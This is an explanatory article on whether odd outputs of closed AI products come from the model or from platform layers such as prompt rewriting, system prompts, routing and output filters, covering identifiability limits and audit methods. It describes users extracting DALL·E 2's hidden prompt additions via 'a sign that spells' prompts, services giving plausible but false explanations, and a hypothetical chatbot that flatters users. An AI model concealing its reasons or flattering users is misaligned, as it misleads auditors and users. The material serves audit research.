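# Model or platform: attributing the causes of behaviour in closed AI systems

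## What lies between a user's prompt and a closed model's answer

A closed AI system is a product whose weights, hidden instructions and request handling outsiders cannot inspect. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many commercial image generators are closed. Users and outside researchers see only the prompt and the answer, but the provider runs a good deal of other software between them, and much of it can change the answer. People tend to attribute a strange answer to "the model", and sometimes they are right, but this other software can also be the cause.

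The *model* is the trained network with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs. The *platform* is everything the provider runs around the model, from the handling of the prompt to the display of the answer. The platform often contains other models, which may rewrite the prompt or check the result. In that case, "the model" means the network that produces the output in question, and the others count as part of the platform.

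*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of a chatbot request into nine layers and records whether an outside experimenter can hold each layer fixed, can vary it, or cannot observe it at all. Image products commonly add another layer, which rewrites the prompt, so a request for a picture is a good example. Suppose a user types "a portrait of a doctor" into a chat app that can generate images.

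### A portrait of a doctor, stage by stage

The five-word prompt is sent along with information about the user's account, subscription tier and session, such as cookies. The provider may also have placed the account in an experimental group (an A/B test) or switched on certain features for it. This stage adds information to the prompt but leaves its wording unchanged. Users can see which plan they pay for and which settings they chose, but normally only the provider can see the experimental group.

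The next step is *prompt rewriting*, which replaces or extends the user's prompt before it reaches the model that produces the output. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the prompts that ChatGPT sent to the image model DALL·E 3, and it filled in details when a request was vague. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT turned "A portrait of a veterinarian" into several more detailed scenes. A request for a doctor might likewise reach the image model as a grey-haired woman in a sunlit ward, though the user mentioned neither hair nor ward. The provider has both prompts, but whether anyone else can read the rewritten one depends on the product. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Image generation* describes a response field that contains the revised prompt.

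The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the provider usually places before the user's message. Memory may add facts from earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* for July 2026 describe Claude's memory as categorised entries that Claude reads and updates during a chat. A short message may therefore reach the model as a small part of a much longer text. An instruction to vary the people in pictures could change the doctor in the picture, and so could a stored note that the user works at a children's hospital. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company that trained the model, the company that built the app and the user each contribute text, mostly without seeing what the others wrote. Some providers publish part of this text. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the core instructions for the Claude apps, but for current models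 it includes only one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off.

These two stages can overlap. In ChatGPT, a language model did the rewriting under a system prompt, so OpenAI could steer the rewriting by editing that system prompt.

*Routing* is the platform's choice of which model or server answers a request. The platform uses the assembled text and its account labels to send the request to a particular machine running a particular *checkpoint*, which is one saved version of a model's weights. The app shows the user a product name, which several checkpoints can share. Wang and colleagues had to pair each chat product with the closest documented model, since providers do not generally reveal which checkpoint produced a given response. They also could not observe how the servers scheduled, batched and cached requests. Developers have the same problem. In a forum post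 titled *Responses API*, one developer who wanted to bill customers exactly could read the token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word) but could not find out which image model had generated the image. OpenAI has since given developers a field for naming the image model, according to its longer guide, also titled *Image generation*.

The image model runs only after the input has been assembled. It in effect assigns probabilities to possible pictures, so some depictions of a doctor are more likely than others. A language model similarly assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the user never sees this distribution.

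*Sampling* draws one output from the model's probability distribution, so the same prompt can give a different doctor on the next try. For text, the settings include temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and top-p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. In a chat app, the provider usually chooses the settings and does not display them.

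A chat model may also output a call to a tool, which is another program, such as a web search. In many products the image generator is one of these tools. According to xAI's *Image generation*, the company's chat model writes the image prompt, chooses the picture's proportions and can generate an image and then edit it within one request. The tool's result returns to the model as further input, and the image the user sees may be an edited version of an earlier one. Users can sometimes switch tools off. Wang and colleagues did so in ChatGPT and Claude, but in Gemini they could only add a line asking the model not to search the web.

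An *output filter* is a separate program that blocks, replaces or cuts off an answer. DALL·E 3 had one that checked finished images and could block them before the user saw them, as well as filters that checked the prompt. When a classifier flagged an image as sexually suggestive, OpenAI's platform resubmitted the prompt with a special flag that steered sampling away from that kind of image. The user would see only the new image and presumably not know that it was a replacement.

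The last stage is display, the only one whose result every user sees. The app renders the formatting, adds citations or buttons, and puts the result on the screen. This matters little for a portrait but more for text, where post-processing can alter what the model wrote.

### An API answer is not the bare model

Most people reach these systems through an *interface*, the consumer website or app. Developers and most researchers use an *API*, which lets them send requests from their own programs and set some parameters themselves. The API is cheaper to test at scale and leaves out much of the platform. Anthropic states that updates to the system prompt of its apps do not apply to the Claude API. There is also no memory of earlier chats and no web search unless the developer asks for it. Even so, the API's answers may reflect more than the model itself.

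An API still places a platform between the prompt and the model, but this platform is thinner than a chat product's and exposes more of its controls. In the image API, OpenAI filters every prompt and every generated picture. The developer can choose between a standard and a less restrictive setting but cannot turn the filter off. When the filter blocks a request, the error message may identify the stage as input, output or unknown, but it does not include the classifier's scores. The developer still gets far more information than a chat user is likely to get from a refusal.

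APIs differ in how far they let developers control and see prompt rewriting. Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud until March 2026. Its *Prompt transformation* states that developers could not disable or customise the rewriting, but always received the rewritten text. For Google's Imagen models, Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that rewriting is on by default and developers can switch it off, but the API returns the rewritten prompt only if the original was under 30 words. A researcher could therefore see how our short doctor prompt was rewritten, but might not be able to do so for a long, carefully controlled one. xAI offers developers who already have an exact prompt a separate route that bypasses the chat model.

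Text models have fixed settings too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list "always-on adaptive thinking" for Claude Fable 5.2, meaning that developers cannot turn off the model's reasoning before an answer. When Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models, they could write their own system prompts through the APIs but had no access to the instructions of the companies that trained the models.

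An API answer is evidence about the model's *latent behaviour*, meaning what the model would do on a stated input, under stated settings, without the platform's interventions. The quality of this evidence depends on the controls. An API answer is also not a reliable guide to how the app behaves. Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI had outside testers use both the API and the app, and warned that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. Wang and colleagues later measured such gaps across three chatbots.

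### Why the model has tendencies, and why providers work around them

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps so that its outputs come closer to the examples it receives. For an image model, the examples are pictures with captions. If most of the pictures captioned "doctor" show one sort of person, a prompt for a doctor that leaves the person unspecified will mostly produce that sort of person, even without a rule about doctors. Language models usually also go through later rounds of training that use ratings to reward some answers over others, and these rounds change the weights in ways that give the model further tendencies.

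Choices about training data can have seemingly unrelated effects. OpenAI filtered explicit images out of its training data, but the filters removed a disproportionate number of images of women, which made the model less likely to generate women. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened the broad filters and relied more on narrow ones. The resulting model tended by default to draw people who looked White, female and young. An observer who saw only the pictures would be unlikely to suspect that a filter for explicit images had affected how often women appeared.

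OpenAI could have tried to retrain that default away, but it reports that it instead tuned ChatGPT's rewriting so that prompts specified more diverse people. A provider has reason to prefer this, because retraining takes new data, a lot of computing and a new round of tests, and it may change behaviour unintentionally. An edited instruction costs little, can take effect with the next request, and can be undone the same day if it goes wrong.

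Practical considerations also shaped the choice among platform changes. OpenAI scored several combinations of instructions and extra rewriting steps against its own idea of good behaviour. The scores are meaningful only for comparing the combinations. The untuned instructions alone scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0; adding a second rewriting step, by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, raised the tuned version's score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 arrangement, citing speed, performance and user experience. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

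In early versions, the rewriting had side effects. It sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. A user who saw this could easily have attributed it to a fault in the image model.

### Which stage did it?

Suppose the user asks for the doctor's portrait ten times and nine of the pictures show a woman. The training pictures might have skewed towards women. The prompt rewriter might have added "female" to most of the prompts, or a stored memory might have recorded that the user is a woman. The account might be in a test group with a different checkpoint. Any of these could produce the same ten pictures. Wang and colleagues, themselves outsiders, write that unless researchers can intervene at particular layers, they cannot tell whether a change in behaviour came from a new checkpoint, revised instructions, some other component or a mixture.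 Prompts and answers alone often fit several explanations, although well-chosen tests can rule some out.

Auditors risk certifying a different product from the one they tested. If the fault is in the app's system prompt, an audit through the API can pass a product that fails its users. A researcher who publishes a finding about a model's values may have measured the effect of an instruction from the provider. If the provider then deletes that instruction, nobody can replicate the result.

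People can also blame a model for poor results caused by automatic prompt rewriting. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, UC Berkeley researchers found in an online experiment with 1,891 participants that automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over its predecessor, DALL·E 2, by nearly 58 percent. Someone who compared only the finished images would have greatly underestimated the new model's improvement.

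Users mostly want to know what they can do about a behaviour. They can clear a memory or reword a prompt, but they cannot change the model's weights. For a regulator, the stage at which the behaviour arose can determine who is responsible, since one company may train a model while another adds the instructions and sells the service. A journalist who reports that a company trained its system to behave in some way, when an employee had added a sentence to a prompt, has misidentified the decision and probably the people who made it.

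The opposite mistake, blaming a bad instruction for a tendency of the model, may last longer. Once the provider edits the instruction and the app's pictures change, the matter seems settled. But the tendency is still in the weights, and it can reappear in any other product that uses the same model without the edited instruction.

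## Why outputs alone do not fix the cause

Asking for the doctor's portrait a thousand times instead of ten would give a much better estimate of how often the product draws a woman, but it would not reveal which stage of the request was responsible. Writing the stages as one formula shows why.

### The chain as a formula

Let x be the prompt the user types, o the output that appears on the screen, and c everything else the platform takes in with the request, such as the account, its stored memories and the date. The probability that this user sees o is

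P(o | x, c) = Σ R(k | x, c) · W(z | x, c, k) · S[Mₖ](y | z) · F(o | y, z, x, c)

The vertical bar means "given". The sum runs over every checkpoint k that the request might reach, every full input z that the platform might assemble, and every raw output y that the model might produce. The factors are:

- R(k | x, c), routing: the probability that the platform sends the request to checkpoint k.
- W(z | x, c, k), rewriting: the probability that the platform turns the prompt into the full input z, which includes the system prompt and any memories.
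- Mₖ, the model: the probability distribution over outputs that checkpoint k computes from z.
- S[Mₖ](y | z), sampling: the probability of drawing the output y once the sampling settings S have reshaped that distribution.
- F(o | y, z, x, c), the output filter: the probability that the user sees o when the model has produced y. If there is no filter, o is always the same as y.

Each route through the platform adds a product of probabilities to the total. If routing picks a given checkpoint with probability 0.9, the rewriter produces a given prompt with probability 0.3, the model then draws a certain kind of picture with probability 0.01, and the filter lets it through, that route adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0027. The formula is slightly simplified. A language model draws one token at a time, so for text the sampling factor is a product of many probabilities, and a tool call repeats part of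 the chain with the tool's result added to z.

A researcher who repeats a prompt records only values of o. If 50 of 100 portraits show women, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and if 5,000 of 10,000 do, it is about 1 point. More portraits give a more precise estimate of P, the composite on the left of the formula, but they can't distinguish between sets of factors that give the same P, because those sets predict the same records with the same probability.

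Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when the available data, with stated assumptions, determine a single value for it. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives a small example in which this is not possible. A population contains two groups with different success rates, and a researcher sees two trials from each member without knowing who belongs to which group. The three unknowns are the two success rates and the size of the first group. Each member has zero, one or two successes, and the frequencies of these results must add up to one, so they supply only two independent equations. Even with infinitely many members, the researcher cannot determine all three unknowns. A platform that rewrites some prompts and leaves others alone is a mixture of this kind, and one portrait per request supplies only one equation.

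### Two products with the same result

Suppose that Product A sends users' prompts unchanged to Model A, which draws women in 50% of doctor portraits. Product B uses Model B, which draws women in only 10%, but Product B also has a rewriter that adds "female" to four in nine prompts. Model B always follows the added word.

Of 900 requests to Product B, 400 reach the model with "female" added and produce 400 women. The other 500 reach it unchanged and produce 50 women. The total is 450 women in 900 portraits, or 50%, the same as Product A. An auditor who concluded from either set of portraits that the model is balanced would be right about Model A but wrong about Model B, which produces women for only 10% of unchanged requests.

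New prompts can separate the two products, but each requires an assumption about when the rewriter acts. For example, given the prompt "a portrait of a doctor with a full beard", Model A would presumably draw almost only men. If Product B's rewriter still adds "female" to four in nine prompts, about 44% of its portraits will show women. But if the rewriter is a language model, it may take the beard as a sign that the user wants a man and leave the prompt alone. Both products would then draw men, and the researcher would not know that the test had failed.

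Ordinary prompts covering many occupations can also test for a rewriter. If the rewriter adds the word equally often for every occupation, Product B can never show fewer than 44.4% women, even for plumbers. A single occupation with 20% women would rule this rewriter out. A long list of occupations that all stay above 44% would support it, although a model that is balanced across occupations would give the same list. Testing more occupations also does not fully determine the cause. Let q be the share of prompts that the rewriter changes and m the model's own rate of drawing women. Each occupation adds one equation, observed rate = q + (1 − q)m, but also one unknown, because m differs between occupations.

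A researcher could also try to bypass the rewriter. If it changes only prompts that do not mention gender, it should leave "a portrait of a doctor, who may be a man or a woman" unchanged, so that Product A stays near 50% and Product B drops to 10%. But the model also receives the extra words, which may by themselves push Model B towards an even split. The test works only if the rewriter leaves the new prompt unchanged and the model responds to it as it would to the original, and the researcher cannot confirm either assumption from the pictures.

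Products that return several pictures per request offer a better test. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, studied data that come in groups, where all members of a group come from the same component of a mixture. They proved that groups of 2n − 1 observations always fix a mixture of n components, while groups of 2n − 2 sometimes do not. Product B has two components, the prompts with "female" and the prompts without, so three pictures per request are enough if all three share one rewritten prompt. The two products then look quite different:

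| Women among the three pictures | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| One | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| Two | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Three | 12.5% | 44.5% |

Product A gives a mixed set three times in four, and Product B does so less than one time in six. A few dozen requests would show the difference, even though both products average 50% women.

This test cannot distinguish Product B from Product A if the platform rewrites the prompt separately for each picture, because the pattern then disappears. If the rewriter chooses among ten different scenes, the test could need 19 pictures per request. The theorem also fixes the numbers but does not identify which stage they belong to. The researcher would learn that four in nine requests produce only women and the rest produce 10% women, but a router that sent four in nine requests to a different checkpoint that drew only women would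 give the same table.

### How much a limited rewriter can hide

Sometimes an investigator has good reason to think that the rewriter changes at most a share q of requests, without knowing what it writes. The observed rate p then limits what the model's own rate m can be. Let a be the share of women among the pictures from rewritten prompts. If the rewriter touches exactly the share q, then

p = (1 − q)m + qa, and so m = (p − qa) / (1 − q)

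The investigator does not know a, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If every rewritten prompt produced a woman (a = 1), m is as low as it can be, and if none did (a = 0), m is as high as it can be. Therefore

(p − q) / (1 − q) ≤ m ≤ p / (1 − q)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. A rewriter that touches fewer requests gives a narrower range inside this one, so the bound also holds when q is only an upper limit.

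With p = 50% and q = 0.2, the model's own rate lies between 37.5% and 62.5%, which would be enough to rule out Model B. With q = 4/9, the range is 10% to 90%, and Model B is exactly at the lower end. If the rewriter may act on at least half of all requests, the range is 0% to 100%, so the observed 50% does not narrow down the model's own rate.

Collecting more portraits reduces only the sampling error. If the 50% comes from 1,000 portraits, that error widens the range for q = 0.2 to about 34% to 66%. A million portraits would bring it back to about 37.5% to 62.5%, but to narrow it further, the investigator has to learn something about the rewriter.

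Econometricians call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data limit a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the idea, as applied to mixtures, to the sociologists Duncan and Davis, who used a numerical example in 1953 to show that splitting a mixture into its components is a problem of this kind. Horowitz and Manski gave the general treatment in 1995, asking what one can learn when some of the data contain errors. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that the answer depends on whether the errors are independent of the values they replace.

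*Skip sequencing* (2008), using Horowitz and Manski's terms, calls data "contaminated" if the errors are independent of the true values and "corrupted" if the errors may depend on them. The bound above is for contaminated data. It suits a rewriter, which acts before the picture exists and so cannot select the prompts that would have produced a man. An output filter acts afterwards, so it can select pictures by what they show. If a filter silently replaces up to 20% of the pictures, it might replace only men with women, or only women with men. The model's own rate then lies anywhere from p − q to p + q, which is 30% to 70% in the example.

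The usefulness of the bound also depends on the figure used for q. When ChatGPT used DALL·E 3, a language model routinely wrote the image prompts, so q was close to 1 and the bound would have been useless. An investigator could instead count only the rewrites that mention gender, but m would then describe how the image model responds to ChatGPT's other rewrites, and the user's five words might give a different rate.

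### Three questions that people ask as one

Outputs can answer the question "Does the product do this?", which is a question about P. The researcher needs enough repeated requests, sent from more than one account through the channel that users have, and a record of the prompts, dates and settings. The answer does not depend on whether the women in the portraits come from the weights or from a rewriter, and it may be all that someone needs to decide whether to use the product in a school.

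The question "Did something change?" compares P at two dates. To answer it, a researcher needs to send the same prompts in the same way both times and know roughly how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose a product draws 50 women in 100 portraits in May and 40 in 100 in June. A gap of that size arises fairly often by chance. If the counts were 500 and 400 in 1,000 portraits each, the gap would very rarely arise by chance. When a researcher compares two channels, an update could arrive between the two measurements. Wang and colleagues therefore held back each question until their API and chat sessions were all ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds.

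A change in P is not enough to identify which factor changed, and factors can change while P stays the same. If a company replaced Model A with Model B and added the rewriter on the same day, the share of women would remain at 50% even though Model B is far more skewed than Model A.

To find out which stage is responsible, the researcher has to see an intermediate result or change one stage while holding the others fixed. For the two products above, it would be enough to read the rewritten prompt or to send the user's exact words to Model B with the rewriter off. If neither is possible, the researcher needs assumptions like the ones about beards and occupations, and should state them along with the conclusion. Sampling settings raise the same difficulty, because a low temperature can make a model's mild preference appear in almost every output.

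Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe the gap between these questions as a weakness of current audits. Many audits test the model alone. Others test the finished application as a black box, which records its outputs but not how they were produced. An audit of the second kind can correctly show whether a product misbehaves and still not help the person who has to repair it.

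### When two causes work only together

Even full access to every stage does not always make it possible to divide up the blame. Suppose a company retrains a chatbot and also adds the instruction "be encouraging" to its system prompt. Users then complain that it praises terrible business plans. The company tests all four combinations:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
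| Old training | 2% | 2% |
| New training | 2% | 40% |

The problem has grown by 38 percentage points. Either removing the instruction or going back to the old training eliminates the whole increase. If each cause is credited with what its removal would undo, the credits add up to 76 points, twice the actual increase. Adding the changes one at a time doesn't solve this, because in either order the first appears to have no effect and the second appears to cause the whole increase.

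One could average over the two orders and assign 19 points each to the training and the instruction, but that split is a convention, and no further experiment could show it to be right or wrong. By contrast, if the new training alone gave 12%, the instruction alone 22%, and both together 32%, the training would add 10 points and the instruction 20, in either order. When effects do not add up in this way, statisticians call it an *interaction*.

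Interactions arise easily in the composition formula because the rewriting stage affects the output only through the model's response to z. The same added sentence can have a large effect on one checkpoint and none on another. Neumann and Singh suggest that the parts of an AI product are often less like the ingredients of a salad, which can be picked out, than those of a blended soup, where the fault may lie in a particular combination.

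They illustrate this with an imagined mental health chatbot for employees. A user writes about feeling overwhelmed. One component fetches the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the case as a crisis. The model receives a crisis plan and writes a serious reply to match, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Each component responded defensibly to its input. Either removing the message history or making the classifier stricter might have prevented the report.

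There may be no single answer in this case to how much of the behaviour each part caused. For a repair, it is usually more important to know what would happen if one part were removed and the rest kept, and that does have a single answer. The answer holds only for the rest as it was at the time. If the new training is still in place, a later instruction to "be encouraging" may bring the praise back.

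### What "the model itself" refers to

In the formula, latent behaviour (what the model would do without the platform's interventions) is S[Mₖ](y | z) for one particular k, z and S. This definition resembles the "simple conditional analysis" of dispositions in philosophy, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes David Lewis's statement of this analysis and discusses its problems.

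One difficulty is the *mimicker*, something that looks like a disposition but is not one. In the stock example, a person who hates styrofoam destroys a styrofoam cup whenever someone strikes it. The cup breaks when struck, but it is not fragile. Similarly, Product B would draw a woman half the time if asked for a doctor, though Model B has no such tendency. An output filter can do the opposite and hide a tendency the model has, much as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The phrase "without the platform's interventions" is meant to exclude both cases.

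*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes prompting a language model as conditioning it on a particular sequence of tokens. The model Mₖ gives a distribution over outputs for each input z, and it has no other distribution that is independent of the input. Deleting the provider's system prompt therefore only replaces one input with another.

Researchers often treat an empty or missing system prompt as one condition among several. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests 20 system prompts, including an empty string, which it puts in the same "minimal" category as "You are a helpful assistant." *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares 72 system prompts with a baseline that omits the system message, for a total of 73 configurations per model. An empty message is not necessarily equivalent to an omitted one, because the software that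 formats a conversation for the model may handle them differently.

This formatting software, the *chat template*, can also add unrequested text. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the template for Meta's Llama model automatically inserted two lines, one giving December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff and the other giving 23 July 2024 as today's date. The researchers removed both so that all their models had comparable prompts. Someone who used the default template and reported results "with no system prompt" would have been testing the model with those lines in its context. They hardly matter for most questions, but they could for a question about recent events.

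Neumann and colleagues point out that developers build core instructions into a model during training, before any company adds a system prompt. Deleting text would not remove these instructions. A rule such as "do not give medical doses" could be in the weights, in the hidden text, or in both, and the refusals might look the same. By the definitions used here, a rule in the weights is part of the model, even if the developer thinks of it as a policy.

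An empty system prompt is a convenient reference point because it adds the least and makes studies easier to compare, but it might be a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour. A company may have trained its chat model mostly on conversations that begin with a system prompt, which would make an empty one unusual for the model. Testing many prompts avoids relying on one odd case. If a tendency appears under nearly all of 73 configurations, researchers can fairly safely attribute it to the model itself. If it appears under six, it is more accurate to say that the model behaves this way under those six. An average over all 73 would depend on which prompts the researchers happened to include.

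Anyone making a claim about "the model itself" therefore has to state the reference conditions: the checkpoint, the complete input including whatever the template adds, the sampling settings, and any tools. For example, "Model B draws women in 10% of doctor portraits" is shorthand for how often one checkpoint does so at certain settings when its entire input is "a portrait of a doctor". The rate m in the bound above also depends on these conditions. If the platform adds a fixed system prompt to every request, m is the model's rate with that prompt.

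Harding and Sharadin (2024) observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that governments and companies put a lot of effort into measuring what models can do, but that the idea of a model having a capability has received little scrutiny. Without reference conditions, two people can disagree about what a model "really" does just because they tested it on different inputs.

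### The bouncer problem

An outsider who cannot work out the cause from the outputs could ask the provider. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) examines how far such an answer can be trusted when it comes from a remote service. Its analogy is a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives each of them an acceptable reason instead, such as wearing white shoes.

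In the formal version, a service makes a yes-or-no decision from a person's features. Some features are legitimate grounds, and the service wants to hide its use of the others. It first computes its real decision. It then builds a substitute rule that uses only legitimate features and gives the same decision for this person, and it explains that rule instead. Such a rule always exists. If the person was refused, the crudest one refuses their exact combination of legitimate features and admits everybody else. There are also many less crude rules, since half of all possible rules based on the legitimate features give the required decision for any one person.

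A single explanation can therefore never expose the deception, because the person who checks it will find that the stated reason applies ("I am wearing white shoes") and fits the decision.

Comparing several explanations can expose a false one. Suppose the club turns away a 62-year-old in disguise and blames the disguise, then admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. Le Merrer and Trédan call these two people an *incoherent pair* because they share every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. They prove that a service has at least one such pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature. Testing every possible input would therefore always reveal whether a service uses one, but realistic services have too many features for anyone to do that.

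To see how hard the search is in practice, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on a German credit dataset of 1,000 bank customers, each described by 24 features. They then took 50 customers and replaced their values for four sensitive features with those of other customers. Changing the sex and marital status feature altered only 0.27% of the credit decisions, and changing all four features together altered 4.25%. From these rates, they calculated that a user would need between 160 and 2,555 test pairs, depending on which features were changed, to be 99% confident of finding a pair with different decisions. A simpler calculation from the same averages, which treats the pairs as independent, gives about 107 to 1,700, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. An organisation could run that many tests, but a rejected applicant could not realistically do so, particularly if the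 service limits requests per account.

Strong discrimination is easier to catch. Le Merrer and Trédan analyse a simplified case in which the service admits half of the favoured group, and everyone it admits from the other group would also have been admitted as a member of the favoured one. One matched pair in ten is incoherent if the other group's admission rate is 80% of the favoured group's, and four in ten are incoherent if it is 20%.

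A single stated reason, even one that fits the facts perfectly, does not establish why the service decided as it did. It does not follow that providers lie, or that a false reason is undetectable. Largely the same applies when a provider states that a faulty instruction caused an odd answer. The statement may well be true, and often only the provider could know, but its agreement with the outputs is weak support when several other causes would fit them equally well.

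The method of matched pairs needs some changes before it applies to chatbots and image generators. Le Merrer and Trédan assume a service that always gives the same decision for the same input. A generator draws its outputs at random, so a picture of a woman from one account and a man from another does not show that the service treats the accounts differently. The tester has to compare rates over many requests. The tester also needs to know which features the service uses. As the two researchers acknowledge, users of a social network, for instance, may not have the full list, and an apparent incoherence could come from a legitimate feature that the tester did not think to match. Even a result free of these problems shows only that the composite P depends on the feature. If two accounts that differ only in the user's recorded sex get different pictures of doctors, that information might have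 entered through a memory, the rewriter or the router.

Even when many users pool the decisions they received, they may have too few relevant cases to check an explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines explanations that claim to hold only near one case, such as "for applicants like you, income decided it". To check such a claim, an auditor needs other cases from the same neighbourhood. If one applicant in a million falls within it, the auditor will go through a million applicants on average to find one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved lower limits on the number of cases required, and these become enormous for data with many features, where the neighbourhoods are often tiny. Their auditor receives cases at random, whereas a tester who can invent applicants could choose them close together. They conclude that checking is infeasible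 for groups of users who can only pool the decisions they happened to receive, and that it would take an outside auditor with access to the model's parameters or even its training data.

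## Prompt rewriting in image generators

Some providers of image generators show developers the rewritten prompt or let them switch the rewriting off. This has given outsiders an unusually good chance to read an intermediate result or to change one stage while holding the others fixed. Before providers offered these options, users of DALL·E 2 found a way to make hidden words appear in the pictures.

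### How a rewriter works

The simplest rewriter is a program that follows a fixed rule. If a prompt describes a person without giving a gender or ethnicity, the program adds a word from a list, so "a firefighter" might become "a firefighter, female". It can do this for every such prompt or only some of them. A rule like this is fairly easy to detect because the same few words keep appearing in the same position.

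A language model can rewrite prompts more flexibly. The platform gives it instructions on what a good image prompt looks like, followed by the user's text. The language model writes a new prompt, and the platform sends that to the image model instead of the original. Since the language model samples its words, two people who type "a firefighter" may get different scenes as well as different firefighters. The new prompt can also include changes that neither the user nor the platform wanted.

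Providers rewrite prompts for several reasons. OpenAI found that, without rewriting, DALL·E 3 could return very similar pictures for the same vague prompt. Adding detail makes the pictures more varied. ChatGPT's rewriting also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and gave specific attributes to people the user had not described. A rewriter can also replace an artist's name with a description of the artist's style. A single rewrite can make several of these changes. If a user asks for a named mayor opening a Coca-Cola plant, the image model might receive a request for a middle-aged South Asian woman cutting a ribbon at a soft drink factory.

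Rewriting has limits as a safeguard. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found public figures in about 3,500 images, including some whom the user had not named. A rewriter cannot remove a name that is not in the prompt, so OpenAI also added a filter that checked the finished images.

### DALL·E 2 and the words on the signs

*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (OpenAI, July 2022) announced a new technique for making pictures of people more diverse. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", but gave no further details. The phrase suggests a change outside the model's weights, which could have been either adding words to prompts or choosing among finished pictures.

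Users soon tested the first possibility with unfinished prompts. Andy Baio typed "a sign that spells". If the platform adds a word to the end of such a prompt, that word becomes the text on the sign. DALL·E 2 returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got an image of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A pixel art version of the prompt produced an image of a woman whose sign read "FEMALE".

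This is good evidence that the platform was adding words, because the word on the sign matched the person holding it. If OpenAI had only retrained the model to draw a wider range of people, there would be no obvious reason for labels to appear in the pictures. Some of the pictures could have another explanation, since the training photographs probably include demonstrators, some with signs containing the word "Black". That explanation is less plausible for "FEMALE" in pixel art. The best control would have been to run the same unfinished prompts many times before and after OpenAI introduced the technique.

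The signs could not show how often the platform added words, since people tend to post the pictures that worked. Even a full count could have been too low. If 15 of 100 unfinished prompts had produced such a sign, the platform could have added words to well over 15 of them, because DALL·E 2 often misspelled words and a word inserted in the middle of a prompt would not have ended up on the sign. The news report described the additions as random, but a handful of pictures can't distinguish a random choice from a rule that depends on the prompt. Baio's prompt did not mention a person either, so the platform may have added words more widely than OpenAI's description implied. Adding words may also have been only one part of the technique.

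OpenAI reported that, in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It gave no baseline, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure describes the product as a whole. If the users were right about the added words, the image model itself was as skewed as before, and anyone who could use it without those words would have got much the same people in their images.

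### What the revised prompt reveals

OpenAI openly described DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting and returned the rewritten prompt to developers in a field of the API response. People no longer had to get the system to write on signs in its images to find out what had been added to their prompts.

In the formula for the whole chain, this field supplies z, the input to the image model, or at least its text. Comparing users' prompts with revised prompts over many requests shows how the rewriter behaves, and comparing revised prompts with the pictures shows what the later stages do. OpenAI similarly tested whether the rewriter had added gender and race where it should, and in what proportions, and checked the finished pictures separately.

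For example, a researcher might send "a portrait of a doctor" 200 times and find that 90 revised prompts specify a woman, 70 specify a man, and 40 leave the gender open. Suppose the pictures match the revised prompt whenever it specifies a gender, and 30 of the other 40 show women. The product then draws women in 120 of the 200 pictures, or 60%. But the rewriter determined the gender in 160 of the 200, and the image model drew women in 75% of the 40 where the gender was left open.

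That 75% is still not the image model's rate for the user's five words, because the 40 prompts contain other additions, perhaps a children's ward or a surgical mask, that can affect gender without mentioning it. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of association in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model that anyone can download. Roughly 60% of their pictures of people "jogging" contained a woman, while about 80% of their pictures of people "running" contained a man. Replacing "jogging" with "running" in a rewritten prompt would therefore lead to many more pictures of men, and a researcher who searched the revised prompts for words like "male" would find nothing.

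An added word can also affect a part of the picture it does not describe. OpenAI gives the example of a concert scene with a female violinist of unspecified ethnicity and a male guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too. Describing him as African did not affect her appearance in the same way, a difference that readers could not have predicted from the two prompts alone.

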